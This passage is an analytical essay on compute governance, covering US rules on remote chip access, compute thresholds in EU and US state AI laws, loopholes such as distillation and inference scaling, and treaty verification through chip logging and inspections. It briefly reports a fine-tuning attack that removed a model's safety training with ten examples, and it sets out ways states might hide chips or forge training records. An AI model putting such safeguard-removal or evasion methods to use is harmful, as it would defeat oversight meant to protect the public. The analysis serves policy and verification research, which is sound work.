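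Other governments' objections are harder to answer. Tencent's chips were in Japan, a close American ally, and the November rule reaches them because they contain American technology. Japan might prefer to decide for itself whom its data centres serve. Singapore and Brazil now need licences that most American allies do not, and BIS has threatened them with import restrictions if they fail to enforce its rule. BIS needs these governments' help because its own officers cannot enter a data centre in Johor and inspect the customer records. China has also objected, and its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

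Supporters of the November rule can reply that a sales ban makes little sense if the same customer can rent the same chip abroad. The rule calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That seems right for very large rentals. A cluster equivalent to 34,000 H100s does the same work for Tencent in Osaka as it would in Shenzhen, and a policy that forbids only the Shenzhen cluster mainly benefits companies with the legal expertise to work around it.

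Rentals are easier to control than sales, which is a better reason to treat them differently than the claim that they matter less. This favours a more lenient policy for rentals, but one with licences, reports and limits on volume. The case-by-case review in the November rule allows such a policy but doesn't guarantee it. Much depends on whether BIS grants licences to ordinary customers quickly enough for providers to keep applying. If applications go unanswered, providers will refuse whole countries, as Nvidia's partners reportedly did in November.

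The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now has to judge data centres around the world on who their customers are, and it is not well placed to do so. Controls on physical chips had already overstretched it. It also has to run a rule that, according to its own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote. Checks at the sale need fewer officials because a few chipmakers do most of the screening, so sales are the right place for the main export control barrier. Providers are the right place to regulate the largest rentals, as long as BIS has enough staff to read what they send.

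## Which placement suits licensing of large training runs?

Export controls depend mostly on who is using a chip, whereas a licence to train an AI model would apply to a particular computation. Whoever enforced the licence would need to know which job it covered, how large the job was and which developer was running it. The developer knows all of this, and a compute provider can measure the job and check who is paying for it, but a chipmaker has none of this information.

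None of the main laws with compute thresholds requires a developer to get permission before training. They use the thresholds to decide who must report, test or publish, and these duties are easier to enforce than a licence would be. A regulator who discovers a missing report can fine the developer and still get the information, but one who discovers an unlicensed run after it has finished is too late to stop the model from being trained. Licensing therefore needs someone other than the developer who can stop a run, and for rented chips that is the provider.

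### Whom the thresholds bind

| Law | Status | Who has duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information, report critical incidents |
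| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Developers, owners of large clusters, and compute providers with foreign customers | Report to the federal government |

GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

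The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds, and it can change the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their compute well ahead, so the Commission may hear of a run before it ends, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still gives 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose models.

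SB 53 binds only developers. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must publish a report when they release a frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). While the RAISE Act was still a bill, its liability test was narrower than SB 53's and required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

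The executive order spread its duties more widely. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from developers about current and planned training, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests (Federal Register, 2023). Anyone who owned a very large cluster had to report its location and computing power. The department was also to propose rules requiring American providers to report large training runs by foreign customers, including those who rented through a foreign reseller. The order did not call for providers to report American customers' runs, so if a developer in Texas rented chips and failed to report its training, its provider's reports would not have revealed it.

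The order also set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. About 100 H100s could do that much computation in a month. A provider would notice that 100 chips were busy but could not tell whether the training data were biological sequences or ordinary text, so only the developer could say whether the lower threshold applied.

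Ansari thinks the order showed that compute-based reporting is administratively workable, but the evidence for this is thin. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reports that no known model had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP by 30 December 2024. President Trump revoked the order weeks later, and the rules for providers never got past the proposal stage.

Congress has not replaced it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. One would require developers of advanced AI to submit to outside audits. A bipartisan draft described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. But it would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at model development, which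 could suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

### Checking a developer's count

The European, Californian and former federal thresholds all rely on developers to count their own compute. Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check the count. Auditors may soon do some of this checking, since Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers are covered.

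A provider's records are the obvious evidence of whether a training run needed a licence. Suppose a law requires a licence for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer rents 30,000 H100s for 120 days and declares a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which needs no licence. The provider can calculate from the bill that the chips did about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming they ran at 40 per cent of peak speed. This doesn't prove that the declaration was false, because developers also use a lot of compute for experiments. But if workload classification shows that one training job ran on all 30,000 chips for 110 of those days, that job took about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same speed, and the developer should have applied for a licence.

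Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers could refuse customers who lack a required licence. The licence might name the developer, the cluster, the dates and the maximum compute, and the provider would stop the job at that limit. The provider would not have to judge whether the model was dangerous. Heim and colleagues compare this to airlines' duty to check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in specified cases. A company that supplies its own compute, such as Google, would be checking itself, so a regulator would need inspectors or auditors there.

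The United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, according to Epoch AI data cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). A US duty on providers would therefore cover most large training runs, while a European one would cover few. The EU can still bind foreign developers because they want to sell in its market, but it may need records held in the United States to check their figures.

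### Clusters that no provider reports

A chip registry would help most with on-premises compute. The executive order relied on owners to report their chips, and its threshold of about 100,000 H100s applied only to chips in a single data centre. A company with 90,000 H100s did not have to report them, although they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. A company with 40,000 at each of three sites did not have to report them either.

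A registry would start with the chipmaker's sales records, so officials could notice an owner who had failed to come forward and add up each owner's chips across all its sites. About 16,000 H100s can complete 10²⁶ FLOP in six months, so a regulator enforcing that threshold could ignore owners with far fewer. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, which would lower the figure to 1,600 chips and make the list of owners to watch much longer.

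The registry would show what an owner could train, but to find out what it had trained, officials would have to ask for the cluster's records, send inspectors or, once the technology exists, read meters built into the chips. They would also lose track of chips that owners resold without reporting it, so the rules would have to require an update to the registry with each sale. A registry that began today would miss chips already sold unless their owners had to register them too.

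### What a training threshold misses

Even an accurate count of training compute can be a poor guide to what a model can do. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways a developer can get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold: fine-tuning, enlarging an existing model, distillation and heavier use of inference.

Fine-tuning is the easiest to deal with. The executive order did not say whether it counted, so a developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, added another 3 × 10²⁵ and argued that neither stage crossed the line. The EU Act counts compute cumulatively and probably includes fine-tuning, while SB 53 expressly includes it. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, which would spare the many people who make small changes to public models. They start from a scaling law, an observed relationship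 in which a model's error falls slowly as compute rises. To cut the error by 2 per cent, the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable, a developer has to multiply the compute by:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up. This is a sensible test of whether a model has become more capable in general, but not of whether it has become more dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improves performance on some tasks using 1 per cent or less of the original compute.

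Enlarging a trained model is harder to deal with. It saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute, so a developer who honestly adds up every stage may still fall below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower threshold for such models, perhaps 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU.

### A distillation example

In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of an older "teacher". Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and never releases it. The developer then uses the teacher to generate 5 trillion tokens and trains a student with 100 billion parameters on them. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, and generating text takes about two.

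| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Train the teacher | 6 × 500 billion × 10 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Generate the text | 2 × 500 billion × 5 trillion | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Train the student | 6 × 100 billion × 5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |

Customers see only the student model, whose training took less than a third of the EU's threshold. The preamble to the AI Act also counts the generation of synthetic data, but the total is then 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still under the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that distillation lets a student match its teacher with, at best, about a tenth of the compute. With that saving, the developer would be selling the equivalent of a 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP model without the duties that apply to one.

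A tenfold saving is probably too high an estimate. Some of the evidence for it is that students can be up to ten times smaller than their teachers, but that doesn't show they are equally capable. Pistillo and Villalobos plot a direct comparison in which the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute than ordinary ones. At that rate, a student as good as this teacher would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold.

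If a developer trains a large teacher model and releases only a smaller student model distilled from it, a training licence would work better than a rule about products, because the licence would apply to the teacher. Training the teacher would occupy 30,000 H100s for about a month, and a compute provider would have a record of that whether or not the developer released the model. California's SB 53 partly covers this case, because it applies to a developer from the moment it starts training a frontier model and requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. But the developer would not have to publish a report on the student if it was below the law's threshold.

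Pistillo and Villalobos propose regulating any student model whose teacher model was above the threshold, or making the threshold ten times lower for distilled models. Either rule would require officials to know where the training text came from, which billing records don't show. The teacher may also belong to another company. Six people made Orca, a 2023 model with 13 billion parameters, by training it on the outputs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. A rule based only on the teacher's size would have treated them like a frontier laboratory.

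### Buying ability with inference

A developer can also train a smaller model and use more computation for each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can make up for about 100 times less training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10²⁶. The benefit usually levels off after that, except in mathematics and coding.

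Training a smaller model and using more computation for each answer is expensive for a popular product. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10²⁶ run at around $100 million, so a run of 10²⁴ might cost $1 million. Suppose an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent and one with 1,000 times the computation costs a dollar. The $99 million saved on training would be gone after about 99 million answers. A chatbot company would soon spend more than it had saved, but somebody who wanted a few thousand answers about making a pathogen would spend only a few thousand dollars on them. The inference gap is therefore most useful to people with a few very valuable questions, including some of the people licensing is meant to stop.

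### Ball's objection

Ball accepts that export controls on chips have worked reasonably well, but concludes that compute governance "simply is not suitable" as a general way to govern AI at home. Governments have so far used it to deny AI to adversaries, and denying AI to their own economies would make no sense. Ball also expects monitoring inside chips to drive some users into an underground market, since people can already run capable models on their own machines.

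Ball objects to compute thresholds partly because they go out of date quickly. Frontier AI advances so fast that a threshold set for today's largest models will soon cover small firms. Companies also update their models almost weekly, and thresholds designed before reasoning models appeared missed some of those models. Ball would instead regulate the companies that build frontier AI, whatever models they make. Private bodies would certify companies that chose to join, and those companies would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Ball thinks a central government regulator would give doctors, lawyers and other professions threatened by AI a single place to lobby for restrictions.

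Defenders of compute governance have good answers to many of these objections. Heim and colleagues wrote before Ball, but they avoid the strongest objection because they rely on provider records, which require no monitoring device in the chip. A licence also need not deny compute to anyone who meets its conditions. An underground market is plausible for small models but not for a run on 30,000 chips.

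Regulators who apply rules to companies still need a way to identify which companies to cover. SB 53's extra duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so a new laboratory with a rich backer and no sales could train the largest model in the world without being subject to them. Compute providers' records or a registry would reveal such a laboratory, so tracking compute can help identify the firms that Ball wants to regulate.

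The developer should hold the licence and answer for its conditions, while the provider checks the size of the run and stops it if necessary. The safeguards Ball wants include resistance to attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, monitoring for illicit requests and government testing before release. A regulator cannot tell from chip-hours whether a developer has these safeguards. Before a run starts there is also no model to test, so a licensing officer would mostly judge how the firm protects its weights, what tests it plans and whether it kept its earlier promises. Heim and colleagues also intend providers' duties to complement the regulation of developers, not replace it.

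Ball supports one measure at the data centre itself, which is faster federal permits for large clusters that adopt strict cybersecurity. A licensing regime could use the same bargain, because someone who steals a model is not bound by any of the conditions its developer accepted.

### Should control move to deployment?

Licensing training makes the most sense if training determines what a model can do. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari argues that this is becoming less true. Models also gain ability from longer reasoning and from software that gives them tools and memory, and developers can compress them to run on consumer hardware. All of this can happen after the training that counts towards a licensing threshold.

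Ansari assesses twenty possible controls on inference and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use, though a company may have the technology without having a control that withstands attack. None of the twenty would be adequate against a state that ran the model itself. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and rated two of them one step more pessimistically.

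When a company hosts a model, controls at deployment can use context that is unavailable when a training run is licensed. The host can see a request for help with a pathogen, and can learn far more about the user's purpose from that request than from any count of FLOP. But Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring training runs does.

A host can also switch a model off. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order this in certain emergencies. A company could switch off copies on its own or rented servers, but not copies that people had downloaded.

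### Open-weight models

Control at deployment is weakest for downloaded models, because the user can remove the safeguards. Gomes cites experiments in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The attack also worked on Llama 2, whose weights are public. OpenAI can screen the fine-tuning jobs that customers send it, but nobody screens what people do to Llama 2 on their own machines. In the EU, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and fine-tuning on ten examples falls far below that standard.

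Gomes argues that restricting open models would push users towards foreign providers and unsupervised copies, and prefers safeguards built into chips, such as FlexHEG and limits on computing that a chip has not attested to. These safeguards suit large training runs better than they suit the problem Gomes describes. A limit low enough to prevent 20 cents' worth of fine-tuning would block almost all ordinary work, and many open models already run on consumer hardware without these safeguards.

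The last practical chance to control an open-weight model is therefore before its developer publishes the weights. This is a reason to keep the main duty on developers even as more of a model's ability comes from inference. A training licence could require the developer to test the model with its safeguards removed, since users will be able to remove them. It could also require the developer to withhold the weights if the model gives serious help with, for example, biological weapons. A licence would bind only developers within the government's reach. An American one would not have applied to DeepSeek R1 or Qwen3.5, two of Gomes's main examples, because both are Chinese.

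Holding back weights also harms countries that cannot train their own models. Gomes cites a 2024 study in which Lehdonvirta and colleagues found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. Elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only advanced AI that a hospital or ministry can run without sending its data abroad. Withholding only the models that failed specific tests would harm these users much less than a general ban on open weights.

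## Which placement suits treaty verification?

A regulator who doubts a developer's figures can ask the compute provider, and a court can make the provider answer. Under a treaty, the party under suspicion may be a government that controls the developer, the provider and the country's chip factories, so all of them can give the same false account. Reports from providers work well for licensing, but they are of little use for verifying a treaty unless outsiders can check them.

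Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list four claims that the outsiders would have to confirm:

- The declared chips really did the work that the state says they did.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
- The state has no large stock of undeclared chips.

A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations in declared data centres but find only 30 per cent of hidden ones. The state would build a hidden one, so the treaty's effective detection rate would be 30 per cent.

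### Shavit's design

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a way to check all four claims for large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) It works like this:

1. **Count the chips.** Monitors record every AI chip that leaves a factory, and a directory follows each one to its owner. If a chip goes missing on the way, its last holder has to answer for it.
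2. **Log what they do.** At random moments, firmware on each chip briefly stops work and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. The owner keeps the copy. The chip stores a hash of it, a short fingerprint that in practice only that exact copy could produce.
3. **Declare the training.** For every run, the owner keeps a transcript of the settings, the data in order, and versions of the weights saved along the way. Inspectors at first receive only hashes of the transcript.
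4. **Inspect a random sample of chips.** Inspectors choose serial numbers and either visit the chips or have them sent to a neutral site. They confirm each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for tampering.
5. **Compare.** The owner must produce a transcript that explains each hash. On a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, they rerun a few short stretches of the declared training and see whether it leads to the logged weights.

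The logging has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy was made. The weights are good evidence because they can take so many values that an owner would struggle to invent a different training history that ends in exactly the same weights.

On the trusted cluster, inspectors could check how much compute a run used, whether its data included forbidden material and how the finished model scores on a dangerous-capability test, all without seeing the model. This would give them far more context than a provider gets from power readings.

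### How many chips must inspectors see?

Suppose a state has carried out a forbidden run, and 1 per cent of the chips on its list hold evidence of it, either a log or signs of tampering. An inspector who picks one chip at random has a 99 per cent chance of missing the evidence. For n chips:

chance of finding evidence = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips on the list held evidence, inspectors who checked 230 at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Checking another 230 would raise the chance to 99 per cent. The sample size needed is about the same whether the list has 100,000 chips or 10 million, just as an opinion poll needs about as many people in a large country as in a small one. If only 0.1 per cent of the chips held evidence, inspectors would need to check about 2,300 for a 90 per cent chance.

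A given run does take up a smaller share of a bigger stock, though. Shavit calculates the share as:

share with evidence = (chips used ÷ chips owned) × chance that a used chip logged the run

If chips save a copy every ten days on average and inspectors work in 30-day periods, the last term is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 per cent. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 4,030 H100s for a year at full speed. In a stock of 100,000, about 3.8 per cent of the chips would then hold evidence, and 60 inspections would give a 90 per cent chance of detection. The table gives Shavit's figures for the same chance.

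| Size of forbidden run (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps the state avoid detection, because inspectors get more chances to sample each chip. Dividing the run among several companies could help, so Shavit would have inspectors treat all of a country's chips, or even all the world's, as one stock. The guarantee and its figures apply only to runs at least twice as large as the threshold, because a copy of the weights from early in a run doesn't prove a violation when the run could have stopped there.

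Shavit estimates that catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, and therefore about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, had 280 in 2021. That comparison is encouraging, but Shavit's estimate is a little out of date. It assumes a world stock equal to 30 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million in 2026 alone. Inspections grow in proportion to total computing power, so a stock of 90 million would need about 700 inspectors, or about 70 if the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP. These figures assume that each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, or four every working day. That is plausible for reading logs but optimistic if many chips need a laboratory examination for tampering.

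### What the design leaves open

The comparison with declared training is the least secure step. Jia and colleagues invented the method of rerunning short stretches of training to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and other researchers have since found ways to defeat it. Treaty verification is harder because a state knows the true training history and might be willing to use twice the compute of the original run to fake a different one. Shavit leaves a provably secure version to future research.

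Some rules would make transcripts harder to forge. If every run has to start from random weights produced by a known procedure, a state cannot pass off one long run as several short ones. A treaty could also require the state to commit to its data and settings before the run starts, when it does not yet know which weights the chips will log. But the state cannot commit in advance to data that the model generates during reinforcement learning. Inspectors can also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a cheating state cannot know every test a forged transcript must pass.

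AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for firmware to distinguish this work from training. Some chips would have to be exempt until such a method existed, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the state allowed inspectors to monitor. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has since made the two kinds of work easier to tell apart, but only if the readings are genuine.

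Shavit's figures are for detection within 30 days after a run ends. By then the state has the model and can copy it. Inspectors could look for runs at a fraction of the limit, which would give earlier warning but require more inspections.

### What accounting can and cannot do

Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on material accounting. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium each site holds, and inspectors check whether the amounts that arrive, leave and remain add up. Chips should be easier to account for because each has a serial number, whereas measurements of nuclear material processed in bulk always have some error. But chips are harder to detect at a border because they are not radioactive.

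The bigger difference is that a correct count of chips doesn't show how they were used. A chip seems closer to a centrifuge than to uranium, the comparison Belfield (2025) makes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Work does not use a chip up, and the same chip can do permitted work one month and forbidden work the next. Shavit makes the centrifuge comparison, noting that the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Inspectors can test the uranium that comes out of a centrifuge, but a chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one that simulated the weather, so they would need activity logs even with a perfect count.

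Accounting also cannot reveal what a state never declared, so the IAEA adds cameras, satellite images and environmental sampling, which can pick up traces of undeclared nuclear work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency's monitoring uncovered undeclared Iranian enrichment plants in the early 2000s and discrepancies in what North Korea declared in the 1990s. Computation, by contrast, leaves no residue to sample, and a hidden data centre gives off heat and draws power only while it is running.

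Chemical weapons inspectors face a problem more like AI's, because ordinary factories use many of the same chemicals and equipment that a weapons programme would. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sorts chemicals by their potential for misuse, collects yearly declarations and inspects declared plants. A member can also request a surprise "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects. Al Ramiah and colleagues want the same right for data centres, and Shavit's system would need it, because random sampling reaches only chips on the list. OPCW members have verifiably destroyed virtually all the chemical weapons they declared, but that record doesn't cover undeclared weapons, and the organisation has also had to investigate chemical attacks in Syria.

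Both precedents suggest that intrusive inspection takes a long time to establish. Belfield points out that the IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement thirteen years after its founding, and that both superpowers long relied on satellites and seismographs because the Soviet Union objected to on-site visits. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections for biological weapons because it feared they would expose its trade secrets. AI companies would probably raise the same objection, so Shavit's trusted cluster matters politically as well as technically.

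### Chips outside the count

No treaty could start with a complete list of AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and had located data centres holding 15 per cent of the total. That leaves 4.5 million chips with no publicly known owner. Governments and chipmakers know more than this, but a violator would need only a small share of the world's chips. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP could be finished in six months with 16,000 H100s, less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

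Shavit accepted that many older chips lacked the necessary security features and that governments might not be able to find them, but expected these chips to matter less as newer ones outpaced them. Belfield similarly argued that chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date within years or even months. Both arguments work for a treaty that covers the frontier as it moves, but not for one that sets a fixed limit, because old chips stay just as useful for evading it.

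If the count of new chips is reliable, though, inspectors have to find hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins, as *How to Catch a GPU* points out. They could compare sales and customs records with declarations, and search for undeclared sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers infrared images especially promising because chips give off so much heat. Power use is another clue, but a government can generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

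The search also gets much harder as the limit falls. Pilz and Heim, cited in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site could hold about 7,700 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would take just over a year to do 10²⁶ FLOP but less than four days to do 10²⁴, the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That treaty would require registration at 16 H100s, which draw about 21 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars, so satellites would not find them.

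A state could also hide chips at sites it has declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists several ways, including mixing them in with declared servers, building secret rooms and moving chips out of an inspector's path. A power meter for the whole site would help. If a state declares 10,000 H100s at a site, which need about 13 megawatts, and the site draws 25 megawatts, inspectors have good reason to ask what is using the extra power.

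### Secret factories

Counting new chips requires knowing every factory that makes them. In 2023 fewer than two dozen could work at 14 nanometres or below, and Shavit proposes continuous video monitoring of their key machines. Other countries could detect a new factory by tracking sales of lithography equipment. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also track photomasks, process gases, specialised chemicals, and the equipment for making HBM and bonding chips together. Importing all of this in secret would be very difficult. China would have less difficulty because it already owns many DUV machines, but it would still have to hide the building, its staff and its power supply.

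Misuse of a known factory is more worrying. About 60 dies the size of an H100's fit on a standard wafer. If half of them worked, about 530 wafers would yield 16,000 chips. A large factory can process tens of thousands of wafers a month, so a state might hide those 530 by recording them as phone processors. If the chips were half as fast, the same computing power would take about 1,100 wafers, still a small share of a month's output.

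Inspectors would therefore have to look at the patterns being printed, or count the chips at the memory and packaging stage, where almost everything is for AI. That count could still miss Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. Shavit adds that packaging plants are more scattered than foundries, so monitors would have to follow each wafer from the foundry to the packaging plant.

### Chips designed by a rival

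American inspectors sampling Huawei chips in China would have to rely on logs produced by a Chinese company's firmware, and Chinese inspectors sampling Nvidia chips in Virginia would have to rely on an American company's. A chip designer working with its government could build in a hidden way to switch off or fake the logs on every chip it makes. Random sampling would not help, because every chip in the sample would have the same flaw. Shavit treats a full solution as beyond the scope of the design.

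As with FlexHEG, an open-source design for the security component would help, and companies including Google, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use one called Caliptra. But inspectors would also have to know that the factory had built what the designer published. Scanning a finished chip and checking its layout against the published design could confirm this, but Baker and colleagues list that as an unsolved research problem.

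They also suggest putting the monitors outside the chip. Network taps would record the data that chips exchange, and a trusted cluster would check whether the declared work explains it. Sensors would measure power use and other physical signals, much like the probes Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson tested. The two governments could examine these devices together before installing them. Simpler versions could work with existing chips from any designer, including those sold before the treaty.

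Monitoring the traffic between chips seems the better approach for rivals, because a large training run cannot fit on one chip and has to move data among many. The method is not ready, however, because nobody has shown how to confirm from the traffic alone that a cluster did only what its owner declared, and the sensors could miss a small job that falls within their margin of error.

The inspected government, by contrast, worries that the monitors will steal its models. Baker and colleagues would let a trusted cluster take in large amounts of confidential data but release very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail".

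### The readiness gap

Ansari rated twenty hardware-level mechanisms for readiness and for how well each suits four situations. The table lists the mechanisms that suit each situation best.

| Situation | Best-suited mechanisms | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Provider records, KYC, workload classification, attestation, licensing | Mostly usable now or soon |
| Agreement between two states | Location checks, attestation, export controls, supply-chain controls, remote disablement | Mixed |
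| Treaty with an inspection body | Meters in chips, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches, physical inspection, supply-chain controls | Mostly need research |
| Industry self-regulation | Provider records, attestation, refusing customers, internal licensing | Mostly usable now |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Nobody has built a governance-grade chip meter or a secure proof of training. Ansari thinks that requiring several governments to jointly approve each training run would be useful mainly for treaties, but this idea is still speculative.

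These ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, without input from a panel of experts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious figure. Physical inspection, restrictions on chipmaking equipment and the monitoring of new factories are exceptions to the pattern, since they are central to a treaty and usable now.

The gap also looks wider because Ansari considers only hardware. Three of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues recommend rely on people: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These need little new technology and can help with all four claims, including the search for hidden data centres. But nobody can say how well they would work. A secret frontier training run needs many skilled people, any of whom might reveal it, but a government can choose loyal staff and threaten the rest.

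### What the proposals would do

Belfield would build on existing institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor large data centres and help members benefit from AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The chip registry could start with reports from just six companies. Random audits, features in the chips and eventually inspections would follow.

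This gives countries that import chips a strong reason to accept inspectors. China has much less reason because it makes some of its own chips, and Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), however, reported early signs that Chinese leaders might be interested in international approaches. Without China, Belfield's scheme could spread common standards among allies, but it would not reassure the US and China about each other. In practice it would be closer to an export control that countries could avoid by accepting inspectors.

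Al Ramiah and colleagues aim for a "pause button" that could stop dangerous training everywhere. They combine a registry and customer checks with chips that need renewable licences or stop after a set number of FLOP, and with quotas on how many advanced chips the world may produce. The quotas are modelled partly on the limits that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets on controlled drugs. Quotas are easy to verify, since inspectors only have to count chips, and they would work even if every mechanism inside the chip failed. But they would also reduce the supply of chips to hospitals and weather services, and would not affect the millions already sold. Licences and FLOP caps would be better targeted but bring back the problem of trusting a rival's hardware, and Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that a state could get around a cap on each chip by splitting the work across chips.

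Scher and colleagues' treaty has the lowest limit and so needs the most intrusive checks, but its list of preparations is useful for any treaty. Governments would start tracking chips, identify data centres that are not publicly known, and refrain from building hidden ones while they negotiate. Each year of tracking before a treaty reduces the number of chips that inspectors later have to search for.

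Ansari suggests moving from domestic rules to agreements between two states and then to a wider treaty. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to work that uses thousands of chips for months, and say the cut-off could be hundreds of thousands. A high cut-off is the realistic choice with the tools available in 2026. Counting new chips has to start at the foundry and the packaging plant, and people who do not work for the inspected government have to collect evidence of use at data centres. Inspectors could begin with serial numbers, power meters, interviews and surprise visits, and add taps and logs as engineers show that they work. These methods might expose a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, but they would not find one of 16.

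## Do controls at several layers reinforce one another?

Because every placement has gaps, many people recommend using several at once. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends that the United States and its partners combine compute thresholds for training, limits on who can query AI models and how much, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. It argues that adversaries would find it much harder to get around all three than one or two. That is true, but combining controls helps only if an adversary has to get past all three and cannot use the same trick on more than one.

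### Two checks and one shell company

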